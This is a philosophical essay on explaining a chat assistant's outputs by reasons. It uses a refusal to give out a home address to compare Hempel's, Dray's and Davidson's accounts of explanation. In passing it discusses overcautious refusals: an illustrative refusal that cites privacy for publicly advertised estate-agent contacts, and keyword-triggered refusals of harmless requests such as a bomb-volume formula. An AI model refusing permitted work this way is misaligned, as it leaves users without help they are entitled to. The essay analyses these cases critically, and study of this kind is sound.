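# Explaining an AI model's outputs by reasons and rational norms

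## What it means to explain an output by reasons

People usually explain one another's actions by giving reasons, as in "She left early because she wanted to catch the train." Philosophers call this a reason explanation, meaning one that cites the considerations for which someone acted. Users of AI systems now ask for the same kind of explanation when they ask why a chat assistant recommended one laptop over another or would not answer a question, and the assistant commonly replies with a reason. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a reason explanation can ever be true of a program's output, and about what evidence would show that it was.

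The word "reason" does not settle the matter, because people use it for other kinds of explanation too. In *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, Stout compares the reason the soufflé collapsed, which is that somebody opened the oven door at the wrong time, with the reason John collapsed onto the sofa, which is that he was exhausted after a hard day at work. Both are ordinary answers to a "why" question, but the soufflé did not take the oven door into account. Philosophers who study agency try to say how the role of reasons in action differs from their role in inanimate nature. It is not obvious which of these roles reasons have in explaining a language model's output.

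### One refusal and five explanations

Suppose a user wants to send flowers to someone who is not a public figure. She gives an assistant the person's name and asks for their home address. The assistant declines and tells her that the person's privacy matters.

A refusal of this sort is what at least one developer asks for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, contains a case in which a user asks for the emails, home addresses and social security numbers of everyone at a firm. The reply that OpenAI marks as correct withholds the home addresses and offers a different route to the people concerned. But a document about how models should behave does not tell us why a given model behaved as it did. For the flowers case there are at least five candidates:

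1. A norm of privacy guided the assistant. The person has not agreed to share the address, and the assistant declined on that account.
2. It followed a flat rule against giving out addresses. Concern for privacy may have led somebody to adopt the rule, but plays no part in applying it.
3. It does what earned reward in training. Refusing such requests scored well, so it refuses.
4. The words "home address" trigger refusals, much as a keyword would in a spam filter.
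5. It continues the part of a cautious assistant, and a character of that kind would decline here.

Several of these refer to training, so they make sense only with some idea of how a language model comes about. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, the making of a chat assistant has two stages. In pretraining, an optimization program adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. The network learns to compute

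P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", it might put the highest probability on "be". The product of this stage continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, and after that on human rankings of responses. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, describes the usual form of the ranking step: a separate "reward model" learns to reflect the preferences of human annotators, and training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly.

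When the user asks for the address, the model receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The pick is commonly a random draw weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling, and so the same request can bring a refusal on one run and something else on another. Both the refusal and the remark about privacy come out of this loop. If "I can't share that" comes first, the model produces the sentence about privacy as a continuation of a refusal already on the page. (Many current models write out some working before they answer. They produce the working by the same loop.)

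A network might get better at predicting text about privacy by coming to represent who has agreed to what. Whether any network has done so is an empirical question that we cannot answer from its training objective. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model merely predicts tokens, so talk of privacy explains nothing about its output. This inference ignores post-training, which optimizes the network for things other than prediction, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

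So all five explanations are still possible, and each predicts the refusal. If a norm of privacy guides the assistant, it will withhold a private person's address from a stranger. A flat rule against giving out addresses would also require it to refuse. Raters who dislike seeing private addresses in a response will have rewarded refusals. The request contains the trigger phrase. And a cautious character, like many in the pretraining text, would decline.

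The model's remark about privacy is only weak evidence that privacy was its reason for refusing. Raters may prefer refusals that give a courteous reason. Cautious assistants also talk this way. Refusals that mention home addresses may nearly always mention privacy too, so a model that had learned only this association would produce both together. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks for a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the assistant refuses, saying it must protect the privacy of private individuals. Estate agents advertise their contact details, and OpenAI marks the reply as a violation. OpenAI wrote the reply as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often models do this, but it shows that a refusal can cite privacy when no one's privacy is at stake.

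The five explanations are rivals only if each is meant to be complete. Reward in training could be how the assistant acquired a norm of privacy, just as praise and scolding are partly how children become honest. Someone who offers the reward explanation as a rival makes the stronger claim that the history of reward accounts for the refusal and that no consideration about the person at that address plays any part.

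### Reasons that favour and reasons that motivate

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a belief, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be the Chancellor's motivating reason. But if she is corrupt, her motivating reason might instead be that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

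In the flowers case, the normative reasons against giving out the address are that the person has not agreed to share it and that a stranger who has it could turn up at the door. A reason in favor is that most people like getting flowers. Normative reasons can outweigh one another, and when they conflict, which one prevails in a given system depends on which of its norms are authoritative. These reasons are all facts about the person, the user and the world, and they would be just as true if the assistant were a keyword filter.

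The privacy explanation also attributes a motivating reason to the assistant, namely that the person had not agreed. This assumes that a machine-learning model can have reasons, which Graff disputes in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. The trigger explanation only cites a cause, as the soufflé explanation does. The flat rule is harder to classify, because "the rule forbids it" can be someone's reason for acting. It may be a clerk's only reason for refusing to release a file.

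Explaining why a refusal happened is therefore different from justifying it, which means showing that it was right. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing but doesn't justify it, since she was faithful and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to distinguish a further sort of reason, the explanatory reason. Othello was moved by her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believed in it is what explains the killing. An explanatory reason need not be anything that the agent considered. For example, the fact that refusals earned high reward could explain the assistant's refusal even if it neither favoured refusing nor figured in anything the assistant considered.

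In the opposite case, the corrupt Chancellor's act has a sound justification, but that justification has nothing to do with why she did it. The same may be true of the assistant. If the words "home address" triggered the refusal, the assistant did the right thing, but the user who says "it refused because privacy matters" has given a correct justification and a false explanation. Fogal notes in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons* that philosophers commonly hold that an agent deserves credit for doing the right thing only if it does so for the right reasons. The difference also matters in practice, because a model that refuses because of a phrase will refuse harmless requests that contain it and comply when the user rewords a request it should refuse.

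Fogal cautions that the things people ordinarily cite as their reasons stand in for a larger body of information, which the listener fills in, and explain only together with it. For example, "because privacy matters" would, taken alone, rule out telling anyone anything about anybody. It explains a refusal to share an address only together with other facts, such as that the address is a home, that the person is not a public figure, and that the user is a stranger as far as the assistant can tell. To attribute the reason to the assistant is to claim that a good part of this background also contributed to the refusal.

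### Conforming to a norm and being guided by it

An assistant conforms to a norm if it behaves as the norm requires, whatever the cause, and is guided by the norm if it behaves that way because the norm requires it. When the assistant refuses to give the address, it conforms to the norm of privacy under all five explanations, but the norm guides it only under the privacy explanation.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, drew the distinction for grammar. Rules "fit" behavior when they truly describe it, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone, and "guide" behavior when they cause it. Quine imagines two sets of rules for English, one old-fashioned and Latinate, the other a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Both pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. In Denmark, the boys at one school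 learn English by the Latinate rules and the boys at another by Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, but each guides only half the boys. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though Quine thinks neither guides them.

Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that unstated rules could also guide a speaker if they were implicitly in mind. Quine replied that such a claim needs evidence beyond the sentences that the rival rules have in common. He suggested looking at which inferences and transformations of sentences the speaker is disposed to accept.

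A language model's ability to state a rule does little to show which of the candidate rules it follows, because a capable model can state the norm of privacy, the flat rule against addresses, and both Danish grammars. This leaves only the causal part of Quine's test. Asking the model which rule it followed is not enough either. Quine considered a similar proposal for grammar, that linguists ask native speakers what the real constituents of a sentence are, and found it circular because that was the question for which the linguists needed a test. The model's answer is also another output of the loop, and it needs explaining as much as the refusal did.

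The flowers case is easier than Quine's in one respect, because the five explanations agree about this refusal but may disagree about the next request, whereas his two grammars agree about every possible sentence. Suppose the user pastes in an email signature containing her friend's home address and asks the assistant to format the address as an envelope label. A sensible privacy norm permits this because she already has the address, but a flat rule against giving out addresses forbids it. OpenAI would allow a similar request, in which a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, because reformatting what the user already has adds very little risk.

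Similarly, a trigger phrase can appear in a request where the relevant consideration is absent. According to OpenAI, a model should give the formula to a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius, but not to a user who asks for the volume in order to buy the explosives. Both requests contain the word "bomb". A model that refused both would conform to the norm in the second case, and someone who saw only that case couldn't tell that something other than the norm had guided it.

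### Opacity of the mechanism and rational opacity

Queloz finds two complaints in the common charge that AI systems are opaque. The first is about the mechanism, since a deep neural network computes a function so complex that nobody can readily follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. The second, which Queloz calls rational opacity, is that we can't tell how the model derived a particular output or why we should accept it.

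As Fogal points out, what counts as a good answer to a "why" question depends partly on who asks and what they already know. A developer who wants to stop a model from refusing the estate-agent request may need to know above all which part of the network malfunctions. That wouldn't help the user with the flowers, who wants to know the reasons against giving her the address.

Suppose an engineer gives a user a full record of how a model came to refuse her request, including every weight, every intermediate number, the probabilities at each step and the random draws that picked the tokens. She could use it to recompute the refusal exactly. She would still not know whether to accept the refusal, because the record lists its causes, and a refusal can have a complete causal history whether or not it was right. The same is true of a pocket calculator. A complete account of its circuits explains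 why it shows 391 when someone enters 17 × 23, and an equally complete account of a faulty calculator explains why it shows 381. We need arithmetic to know which number to accept.

How the model derived the refusal is harder to separate from the mechanism. If the assistant did work from the fact that the person had not agreed, then something in the record corresponds to that fact, and the refusal depended on it. But the record is not labeled, so someone would have to show which numbers represent that fact, and that the output would have been different if those numbers had been. Until then, even a full mechanical account could leave the user knowing no more about why the assistant refused.

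Queloz thinks it would help her to see how the output connects with other judgments. Understanding the thought that something is a dog requires grasping some of what follows from it, for instance that it is not a bird. Likewise, she understands the refusal when she sees what supports it and what else it commits the assistant to. For example, the assistant should also withhold the person's private phone number, but it may give her the address of a florist. The supporting principles should also be few and stable. Queloz does not want a model whose attitude is "If you don't like my principles, I have others", and observes that language models still tend to contradict in one conversation what they asserted in another. All of this is meant to help the user understand the output, and it does not require the model itself to understand anything.

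Queloz's definition of rational opacity joins two questions, though, and answering one may not answer the other. A well-connected set of principles can show the user why she should accept the refusal. Queloz also claims that setting out such principles lets others verify that a decision really rests on the right considerations, and mentions judges and hospital ethics committees, from whom we expect this. That claim seems too strong, because a judge who has taken a bribe can write an opinion in which every step follows from settled law, and the ruling may even be correct. Readers of the opinion learn why they should accept the ruling, but not why the judge gave it. Similarly, the assistant's remark about privacy could show the user why she should accept the refusal without showing why the assistant refused.

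## Deriving an output from laws

On one classical account, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, given the circumstances and the laws of nature. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gave this account its standard form, which philosophers call the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek word for law, or the covering-law model. An explanation of this kind aims to show why the assistant's refusal occurred, whether or not the refusal was right. The assistant's remark about privacy failed to show this.

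Hempel and Oppenheim begin with a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury column dips briefly and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands much more than the glass did, and the column climbs. Some of the statements in this account describe particular conditions, for instance that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will dip and then rise. The general form is

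C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (the event).

An argument of this form is an explanation only if it meets four conditions. E must follow deductively from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law that the deduction needs. They must also be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation until new evidence came in and stop being one afterwards, whereas we would say it had never been correct.

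They also held that explanation and prediction share one structure. The same premises explain E if we find them after it has happened, and predict it if we have them beforehand. So an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" is not fully adequate, since it states no law and leaves out most of the relevant conditions. "The assistant refused because she asked for an address" is inadequate for the same reasons.

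The 1948 paper set aside laws that give only a probability. Hempel later covered them with the inductive-statistical model, in which the premises make the event likely without entailing it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) lists two requirements he placed on the model: the probability should be as close to 1 as possible, and the explanation must take account of all available relevant knowledge. Suppose an assistant declines 95% of all requests for addresses but only 40% of those that mention a delivery. Under the second requirement, someone who knows that a refused request mentioned a delivery can't explain the refusal by citing the 95%.

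### The forward pass as a deduction

A forward pass is one run of a language model, from input tokens to scores for the next token. It consists of arithmetic, so we can write it as a deduction. As an example, we can use a network far smaller than any real one, with two input numbers and two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer.

- Conditions: the inputs are 1 and 2. The weights for declining are 0.4 and 0.8, and the weights for complying are 1.0 and −0.5.
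- Laws: a machine running this program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a token's score. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total.

It follows that

score(decline) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.0
score(comply) = 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0
P(decline) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88.

A real model has many layers and often billions of weights, but the argument has the same form. Its law is the empirical claim that this machine, with this program and these weights, carries out this computation on any input. The mathematics alone is not a law of nature, because it would be true whatever happened inside the computer, whereas a faulty chip would make this claim false. If the claim is true, the derivation meets all four conditions, and anyone who has the weights and the request can work out the 0.88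 before the machine does. Few explanations of human behaviour come close to this. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a crash in cotton prices in 1946 and concede that nobody could yet state the relevant economic and psychological laws with any precision.

The derivation explains why the probability of declining was 0.88, but not why the assistant declined, because that also depended on a random draw. Suppose the program picks a number between 0 and 1 and declines if the number is below 0.88. If the log shows that it picked 0.35, we can add this to the conditions, and the refusal follows deductively. Without the number, we have only an inductive-statistical explanation, which gives the refusal a probability of 0.88.

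In about 12 runs out of 100, the assistant would comply with the same premises in place. Hempel required an explanation to make its outcome highly probable, so by his standard we can explain the refusals but not the compliances. That seems wrong, since we know just as much about how each came about. The philosopher Wesley Salmon rejected this requirement, as Mattioli and colleagues recount, and held that statistical explanations must cover unlikely events too.

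A full reply is a further difficulty because it takes many draws. If a refusal is 40 tokens long and each token had a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact wording was 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. The premises may therefore make a refusal very likely but this wording very unlikely. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, calls an explanation partial when it shows only why an event of some wider class occurred. His example is a slip of the pen by Freud, who was short of patients in September, had one due on 20 October, and wrote the October date among his September notes. A law that slips express wishes would lead us to expect a slip expressing his wish for that date to arrive, but not this particular slip. Likewise, an explanation of why the assistant refused need not explain why it mentioned privacy.

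The derivation, like the engineer's full record of a refusal, lists causes but no reasons, and none of the four conditions requires it to include reasons. It is compatible with all five explanations of the flowers refusal, since each would have to be true of some set of weights.

### The flagpole and the pill

An argument can meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions and still fail to explain its conclusion. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, set out the two best-known counterexamples as premises and conclusions. In the first, the height of a flagpole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light and geometry entail and explain the length of the flagpole's shadow. But the length of the shadow, the elevation of the sun and the same laws also entail the height of the flagpole. This reversed argument is also valid and has true premises, but the shadow's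 length doesn't explain the flagpole's height.

The same reversal works on the small network. If we know that the probability of declining was 0.88 and the score for complying was 0, we can use the rule for converting scores into probabilities to deduce that the score for declining was about 2.0. But the probability does not explain the score, because the network computed the score first. Similarly, a researcher working back from a refusal may correctly infer that some internal score was high, but the refusal does not explain why it was high.

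The second counterexample comes from Salmon. John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no male who regularly takes them gets pregnant, so John Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Hempel's conditions ensure that the premises are enough for the conclusion, but they do not exclude irrelevant ones.

The same problem arises with AI models. Suppose an assistant declines all requests for home addresses. It then declines every such request that contains the word "please", so we can derive its refusal from that generalization and the fact that the user said "please", although the word made no difference. A true generalization can also include a good reason that had no effect on the output. The assistant declines every request for the home address of someone who has not agreed, and this person had not agreed,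 so it follows that the assistant declined. This looks like the privacy explanation, but if the assistant follows a flat rule against giving out addresses, consent is as irrelevant to its refusal as the pills are to John Jones's not becoming pregnant.

Logicians also found faults in the formal definition later in Hempel and Oppenheim's paper, which Kaplan (1961) tried to repair in *Explanation Revisited*. The flagpole and pill examples are harder to deal with because they also satisfy the informal conditions. Valentino and Freitas conclude that an explanation must cite some of the event's causes, and that being able to predict the event is necessary but not sufficient. A forward pass does better by this standard than the argument about consent, provided we run it in the order the machine computes. It may still include irrelevant premises, since a full list of weights normally includes many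 that made no difference to this output.

### Hempel's schema for rational action

Hempel and Oppenheim thought the model covered reasons too. They argued that when a person acts for a goal, her desire for the goal and her belief that the action will achieve it move her to act. She has both before she acts, so they can go among the particular conditions. This was their reply to a possible objection, that something in the future moves her, as it never moves a falling stone. They replied that the goal cannot be what moves her, because it may never come about.

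Hempel later gave the resulting explanation a form of its own:

1. The agent was in situation C.
2. The agent was rational.
3. Any rational agent in C does X.
4. So the agent did X.

The situation in the first line includes the agent's surroundings, what she was trying to achieve, what she believed about her circumstances and options, and any moral or other norms she was committed to. Her beliefs need not be true or even well supported. A man who walks around a ladder because he thinks that passing under it brings bad luck may be acting rationally, given that belief. The second line is a factual claim about the agent, and the third is the covering law. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) reproduces a 1963 version in which the third line states only that any rational agent "will probably do x". The fourth line then no longer follows deductively, and the explanation becomes inductive-statistical.

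Hempel proposed the schema in reply to the philosopher of history William Dray, who thought that explaining an action by reasons meant showing that it was appropriate. Hempel objected that this can't explain why anyone did it. If declining was appropriate, we have grounds to believe that declining would have been rational, but none to believe that the assistant declined. To conclude that it did, we need the further premise that it was disposed to do what was rational. Patten, in *Carl Hempel*, describes this change as replacing an evaluative principle with an empirical law.

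In this schema, rationality is therefore a disposition that an agent has or lacks, not a standard for judging her. Hempel compares it to verbal aptitude. Psychologists' ideals may influence how they design an aptitude test, but once they have settled on the test, a person's score does not depend on anyone's ideals. He also compares rationality to magnetism. Calling an iron bar magnetic implies that it will behave in certain ways in certain tests, and connects it with a theory of electric and magnetic fields. Similarly, calling someone rational implies that she will tend to act in certain ways, given her aims and beliefs. If a critic doubts an explanation of this kind, evidence that she generally does X in such circumstances would help to answer him, even if X were foolish, but proof that X was the right thing to do would not.

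This seems right, because it keeps explanation separate from justification and allows evidence to count against the claim that an agent is rational. But the schema can explain an assistant's refusal only if there is a law to put in its third line.

### Is "any rational assistant declines here" a law?

A law that explains why an assistant refuses to give a stranger a private person's home address must specify the assistant's aims as well as its rationality. Not every rational assistant would refuse, since one that a data broker had built to sell addresses would supply the address. We could specify, for instance, that the assistant aims both to protect third parties and to help the user.

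That is still not enough, because rational agents with the same aims and information may choose differently. Hempel illustrates this with two urns, one containing platinum and lead balls and the other gold and silver, both in unknown proportions. You may keep one ball drawn from either urn, and platinum, gold, silver and lead are worth 1000, 100, 10 and 1 to you. A rule that makes the worst outcome as good as possible requires you to draw from the second urn, where you get at least silver. A rule that aims for the best possible outcome requires you to draw from the first, where you might get platinum. Decision theorists have defended several such rules and have not agreed on one. An assistant that does not know whether the user is an admirer or a stalker faces a similar choice. The rule that guards against the worst outcome requires it to decline, while the rule that aims for the best may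 require it to comply.

We could also add the assistant's attitude to risk and the exact weight it gives to privacy. Eventually the third line becomes the claim that any rational agent declines if it wants above all to withhold addresses and knows that complying would reveal one. This is true, but only because we would not call an agent rational if it did otherwise. It doesn't describe how any actual system behaves, so it isn't a law in Hempel's sense.

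Hempel saw a danger that the assumption that people act rationally could never be tested. We usually rely on that assumption to work out what people want and believe from what they do. If Henry believes the streets are slushy, he will put on galoshes only if he wants to keep his feet dry. If he goes out in his slippers, we can conclude that he did not know about the slush or did not mind wet feet, and never have to conclude that he was irrational. Hempel replied that we sometimes have independent evidence of what a person wants and believes. If her action doesn't fit that evidence, we may decide that she overlooked something she knew, forgot part of her aim or made a mistake in her reasoning, especially if she was tired or in a hurry.

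No result can refute the schema in the same way, as long as its defender can adjust the beliefs, aims and rationality attributed to the assistant after each result. If the assistant complies on the next run of the identical request, as the small network would about 12% of the time, the defender could say that it was not rational on that run, or that any rational agent only probably declines. If the user rewords the request as a delivery query and gets the address, the defender could say that the assistant took her for a courier, or that it cared more about being helpful than we thought. We might ask a person what she had believed and trust her answer if we knew her to be honest, but the assistant's answer would be another output to explain.

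Hempel and Oppenheim had already warned against motives that people supply only after the event. In an example they quote from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel, a town is heavily bombed, and we find it as easy to understand why its people would lose morale as why they would become defiant. To avoid supplying motives after the event, a researcher would have to establish the assistant's aims and beliefs from other evidence and then predict which requests it will refuse. For instance, she might test whether it reliably does what is needed to achieve the aims it is given in unrelated tasks, such as planning a budget. If it does, and it has been instructed to protect private people from strangers, she can predict that it will also withhold the person's phone number. If it gives the number to someone it has just described as a stranger, that counts against the explanation.

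She might then find it simpler to drop "rational" and say that this assistant declines in situations of this kind. Hempel's argument supports this, since he says that an agent's general tendency to do X has explanatory force whether or not X is rational. But an assistant that reacts only to the words "home address" has such a tendency too. The schema gives a reason explanation only if the tendency depends on the assistant's aims and its beliefs about its situation, which a record of refusals alone does not show.

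### Nomological Deductive Reasoning

*Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs* (Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino, 2025) uses Hempel's model as a design for software that explains credit decisions. Fifteen hand-written rules serve as the laws. One rule classifies applicants with more than two existing loans as high risk, and another classifies applicants who own property as not high risk. The applicant's data supply the particular conditions.

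The prediction comes from a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, here 100. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino trained it on 700 records from a public set of 1,000 German credit applicants. A reasoning engine then checks whether the forest's prediction follows from the rules and the applicant's data. If it does, the engine fills in a template to explain the prediction. If it doesn't, the system issues a warning or asks for more information. In one explanation, the system tells an applicant that he is a bad credit risk "based on banking laws" because he has multiple financial obligations and his loan has a risky purpose.

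Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino report that 97% of the predictions on the remaining 300 records were correct, that at least one rule covered each prediction, and that no prediction conflicted with the rules. The first figure measures how well the system classifies applicants. The other two measure whether the predictions agree with the rules, not whether the rules produced them.

The paper gives two different answers to that question. In one, the model must use the rules before it makes a prediction. In the other, the forest predicts first and the engine then checks the result against the rules. If the second is correct, the deduction may justify the prediction, but it does not explain why the forest made it. One could test which description is correct by deleting a rule and seeing whether any predictions change.

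Perfect agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rules can contradict one another. An applicant with three loans and a house is high risk by one rule and not high risk by another, so the engine can support the forest's output either way. Hempel and Oppenheim would not accept either derivation, since the two rules cannot both be true of this applicant. Some property owners are probably not safe borrowers, so at least some of the rules would have to become statistical. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that the system cannot handle conflicting rules or uncertainty, and they have not yet tested its explanations on users.

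Older expert systems did not have this gap between deduction and prediction. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, reached its advice by applying rules, so a list of the rules it had applied explained how it reached that advice. Mattioli and colleagues contrast such systems with the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a simpler one that approximates it. They argue that without a proven link between the two models, we have no basis for treating the simpler model's explanation as an explanation of the original. A rule base used alongside a random forest needs the same proven link. Without it, an applicant might pay off his other loans because of the rule base's explanation, and the forest may still classify him as a bad risk.

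## Reconstructing the reasoning that would make an output rational

Dray, the philosopher whom Hempel's schema was meant to answer, thought that reason explanations did not need laws about rational agents. In *The Rationale of Actions* (1957), he argued that to explain an action is to show that it was the thing to do, given the agent's beliefs, aims and principles. Such an explanation is a rational reconstruction, an account of the premises, aims and reasoning steps that would make an action, or a model's output, the rational one.

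### Dray's "thing to have done"

Dray takes an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In the summer of 1688, Louis XIV of France stopped putting military pressure on Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Trevelyan calls this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explains why he made it. Louis was annoyed with James II of England, who had just refused his help. He also calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. He was wrong about the war, but once we know he expected one, we can follow his reasoning to his decision.

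Dray requires only that we can construct the calculation Louis would have gone through if he had had more time, or if someone had asked him to account for his decision. Dray does not claim that Louis recited this calculation to himself, since people often see immediately what to do. Louis himself might have had to construct it afterwards to understand what he had done.

Reconstruction is simplest when the agent did just what we would have done. In harder cases the reconstruction has to include unusual circumstances, false beliefs, aims we don't share or principles we reject, and Dray requires positive evidence for each. A historian who wants to understand Disraeli reads his dispatches, letters and speeches to learn how he saw his problem, and may have to withdraw an explanation if Disraeli turns out not to have known some crucial fact. The historian must also be able to follow the agent's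 calculation to its conclusion. If an agent's stated reason would not support the action even given all her odd beliefs and aims, quoting it does not explain what she did.

*Dray on Rational Explanation* sets out the resulting schema in three lines:

1. The agent was in a situation of kind C.
2. In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is X.
3. So the agent did X.

Dray uses what he calls a principle of action, a judgment about what to do, where Hempel uses a law about rational agents. An exception refutes a law, or at least forces us to modify it, but it need not refute a principle. Suppose the principle is that when a stranger asks for a private person's home address, the thing to do is decline. If an assistant declines nine of these requests and complies with the tenth, it is not a law that the assistant declines such requests, but Dray would still allow us to explain the nine refusals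 by the principle.

This seems too lenient, because the nine requests may have contained a trigger phrase that the tenth lacked. The principle would then justify the nine refusals without explaining any of them. Hempel objected to Dray's schema on these grounds and quoted a similar objection from the philosopher John Passmore, who pointed out that we could cite a good reason to justify what we did even if it had no influence on us.

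Dray would reply that "because" has two meanings. According to Trevelyan, King William lived at Hampton Court when he could, away from the London smoke, because he had weak lungs. This may mean that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, or that any sensible person would have, and Dray thinks the explanation can be adequate on either reading. But both readings assume that William went there to avoid the smoke. If he had gone only for the gardens, avoiding the smoke would still have been sensible, but the explanation would be false. Hempel seems right that Dray's schema leaves something out, but it doesn't follow that the missing premise has to be a law about rational agents.

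### Davidson's "because"

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action, a condition that Dray and others had left out. Suppose a man wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help, but exercises only because a friend goes to the same gym. Wanting to lose weight gives him a reason to exercise, but it is not why he does it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises the argument by saying that we have many reasons for acting as we did, but only one of them is the reason we did it.

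Davidson took a reason to be a pair of attitudes: a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire to lose weight or a sense of duty, and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. He agreed with Dray that such a pair shows what could be said for the action from the agent's point of view. But it does this whether or not it moved the agent, and only the claim that the pair caused the action distinguishes the reason she acted on from the others she had. She may not know which reason that was. Davidson imagines someone who wants both to spare Charles pain and to be rid of him, poisons him, and is wrong about which motive led to the poisoning.

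Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning that consensus and making the causal view dominant again.

Davidson accepted that where there is a cause there is a law, but he denied that the law has to mention reasons, so a causal view doesn't require a law about rational agents. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody should look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. The law that covers the case will describe the same events in other terms, probably physical ones.

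Davidson's view is helpful for language models because we already have a law that covers the forward pass. The law is stated in terms of weights and sums, not privacy, but on his view that doesn't rule out explaining a refusal by privacy. We have to show that some part of the computation amounted to the assistant taking into account that the person had not agreed, and that this part caused the refusal.

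### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson found that even this was not enough. He describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have made it rational, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

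A causal chain can also deviate after the agent acts. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired because he wanted to kill the victim, and the victim died, but it is doubtful that the man killed him intentionally.

A reason must therefore cause an action in the right way. According to Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Davidson thought any attempt to specify that way was hopeless and even harmful. Keil calls this view "defeatism" but defends it as containing a valuable insight.

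Deviant chains are easy to imagine in a language model. Suppose an assistant writes out its working before it answers. The fact that the person has not agreed to share her address leads it to write the word "stalker", and this word triggers a refusal in any context, even a request for help with a crime novel. The lack of consent caused the refusal, because if she had agreed, the assistant would not have written the word and would have complied. But the assistant did not treat the lack of consent as a reason against sharing the address, just as the climber did not treat the wish to be rid of the weight as a reason to let go.

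An explainer who had found that the refusal depended on consent would therefore also need to know how it did. If the model treated lack of consent as a reason against sharing, it should matter more when the information is more dangerous, and hardly at all when the user already has the address. A trigger word would not usually produce that pattern. This test does not define "the right way", but it would rule out this deviant chain.

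### Predicting an output by assuming rationality

Causal claims of this kind are hard to establish, so someone explaining an output may prefer to make a weaker claim. Karl Popper, Allen Newell and Daniel Dennett each proposed a way to predict behaviour by assuming it is rational, without describing any inner reasoning.

Popper, a philosopher of science, wanted social scientists to explain people's actions by modeling their situation, including their aims, their information and the institutions around them. The explanation then assumes that people act in a way that is adequate to that situation, which Popper called the rationality principle. He admitted that the principle was nearly empty and, strictly speaking, false, because people do not always act adequately, but he found it too useful to give up. If a prediction failed, he would revise the model and keep the principle. In the flowers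 case, the situation includes the developer's instructions, the user's message and the fact that the assistant can't check who she is. An explainer who follows Popper has to get these facts right but doesn't have to claim anything about what happens inside the network.

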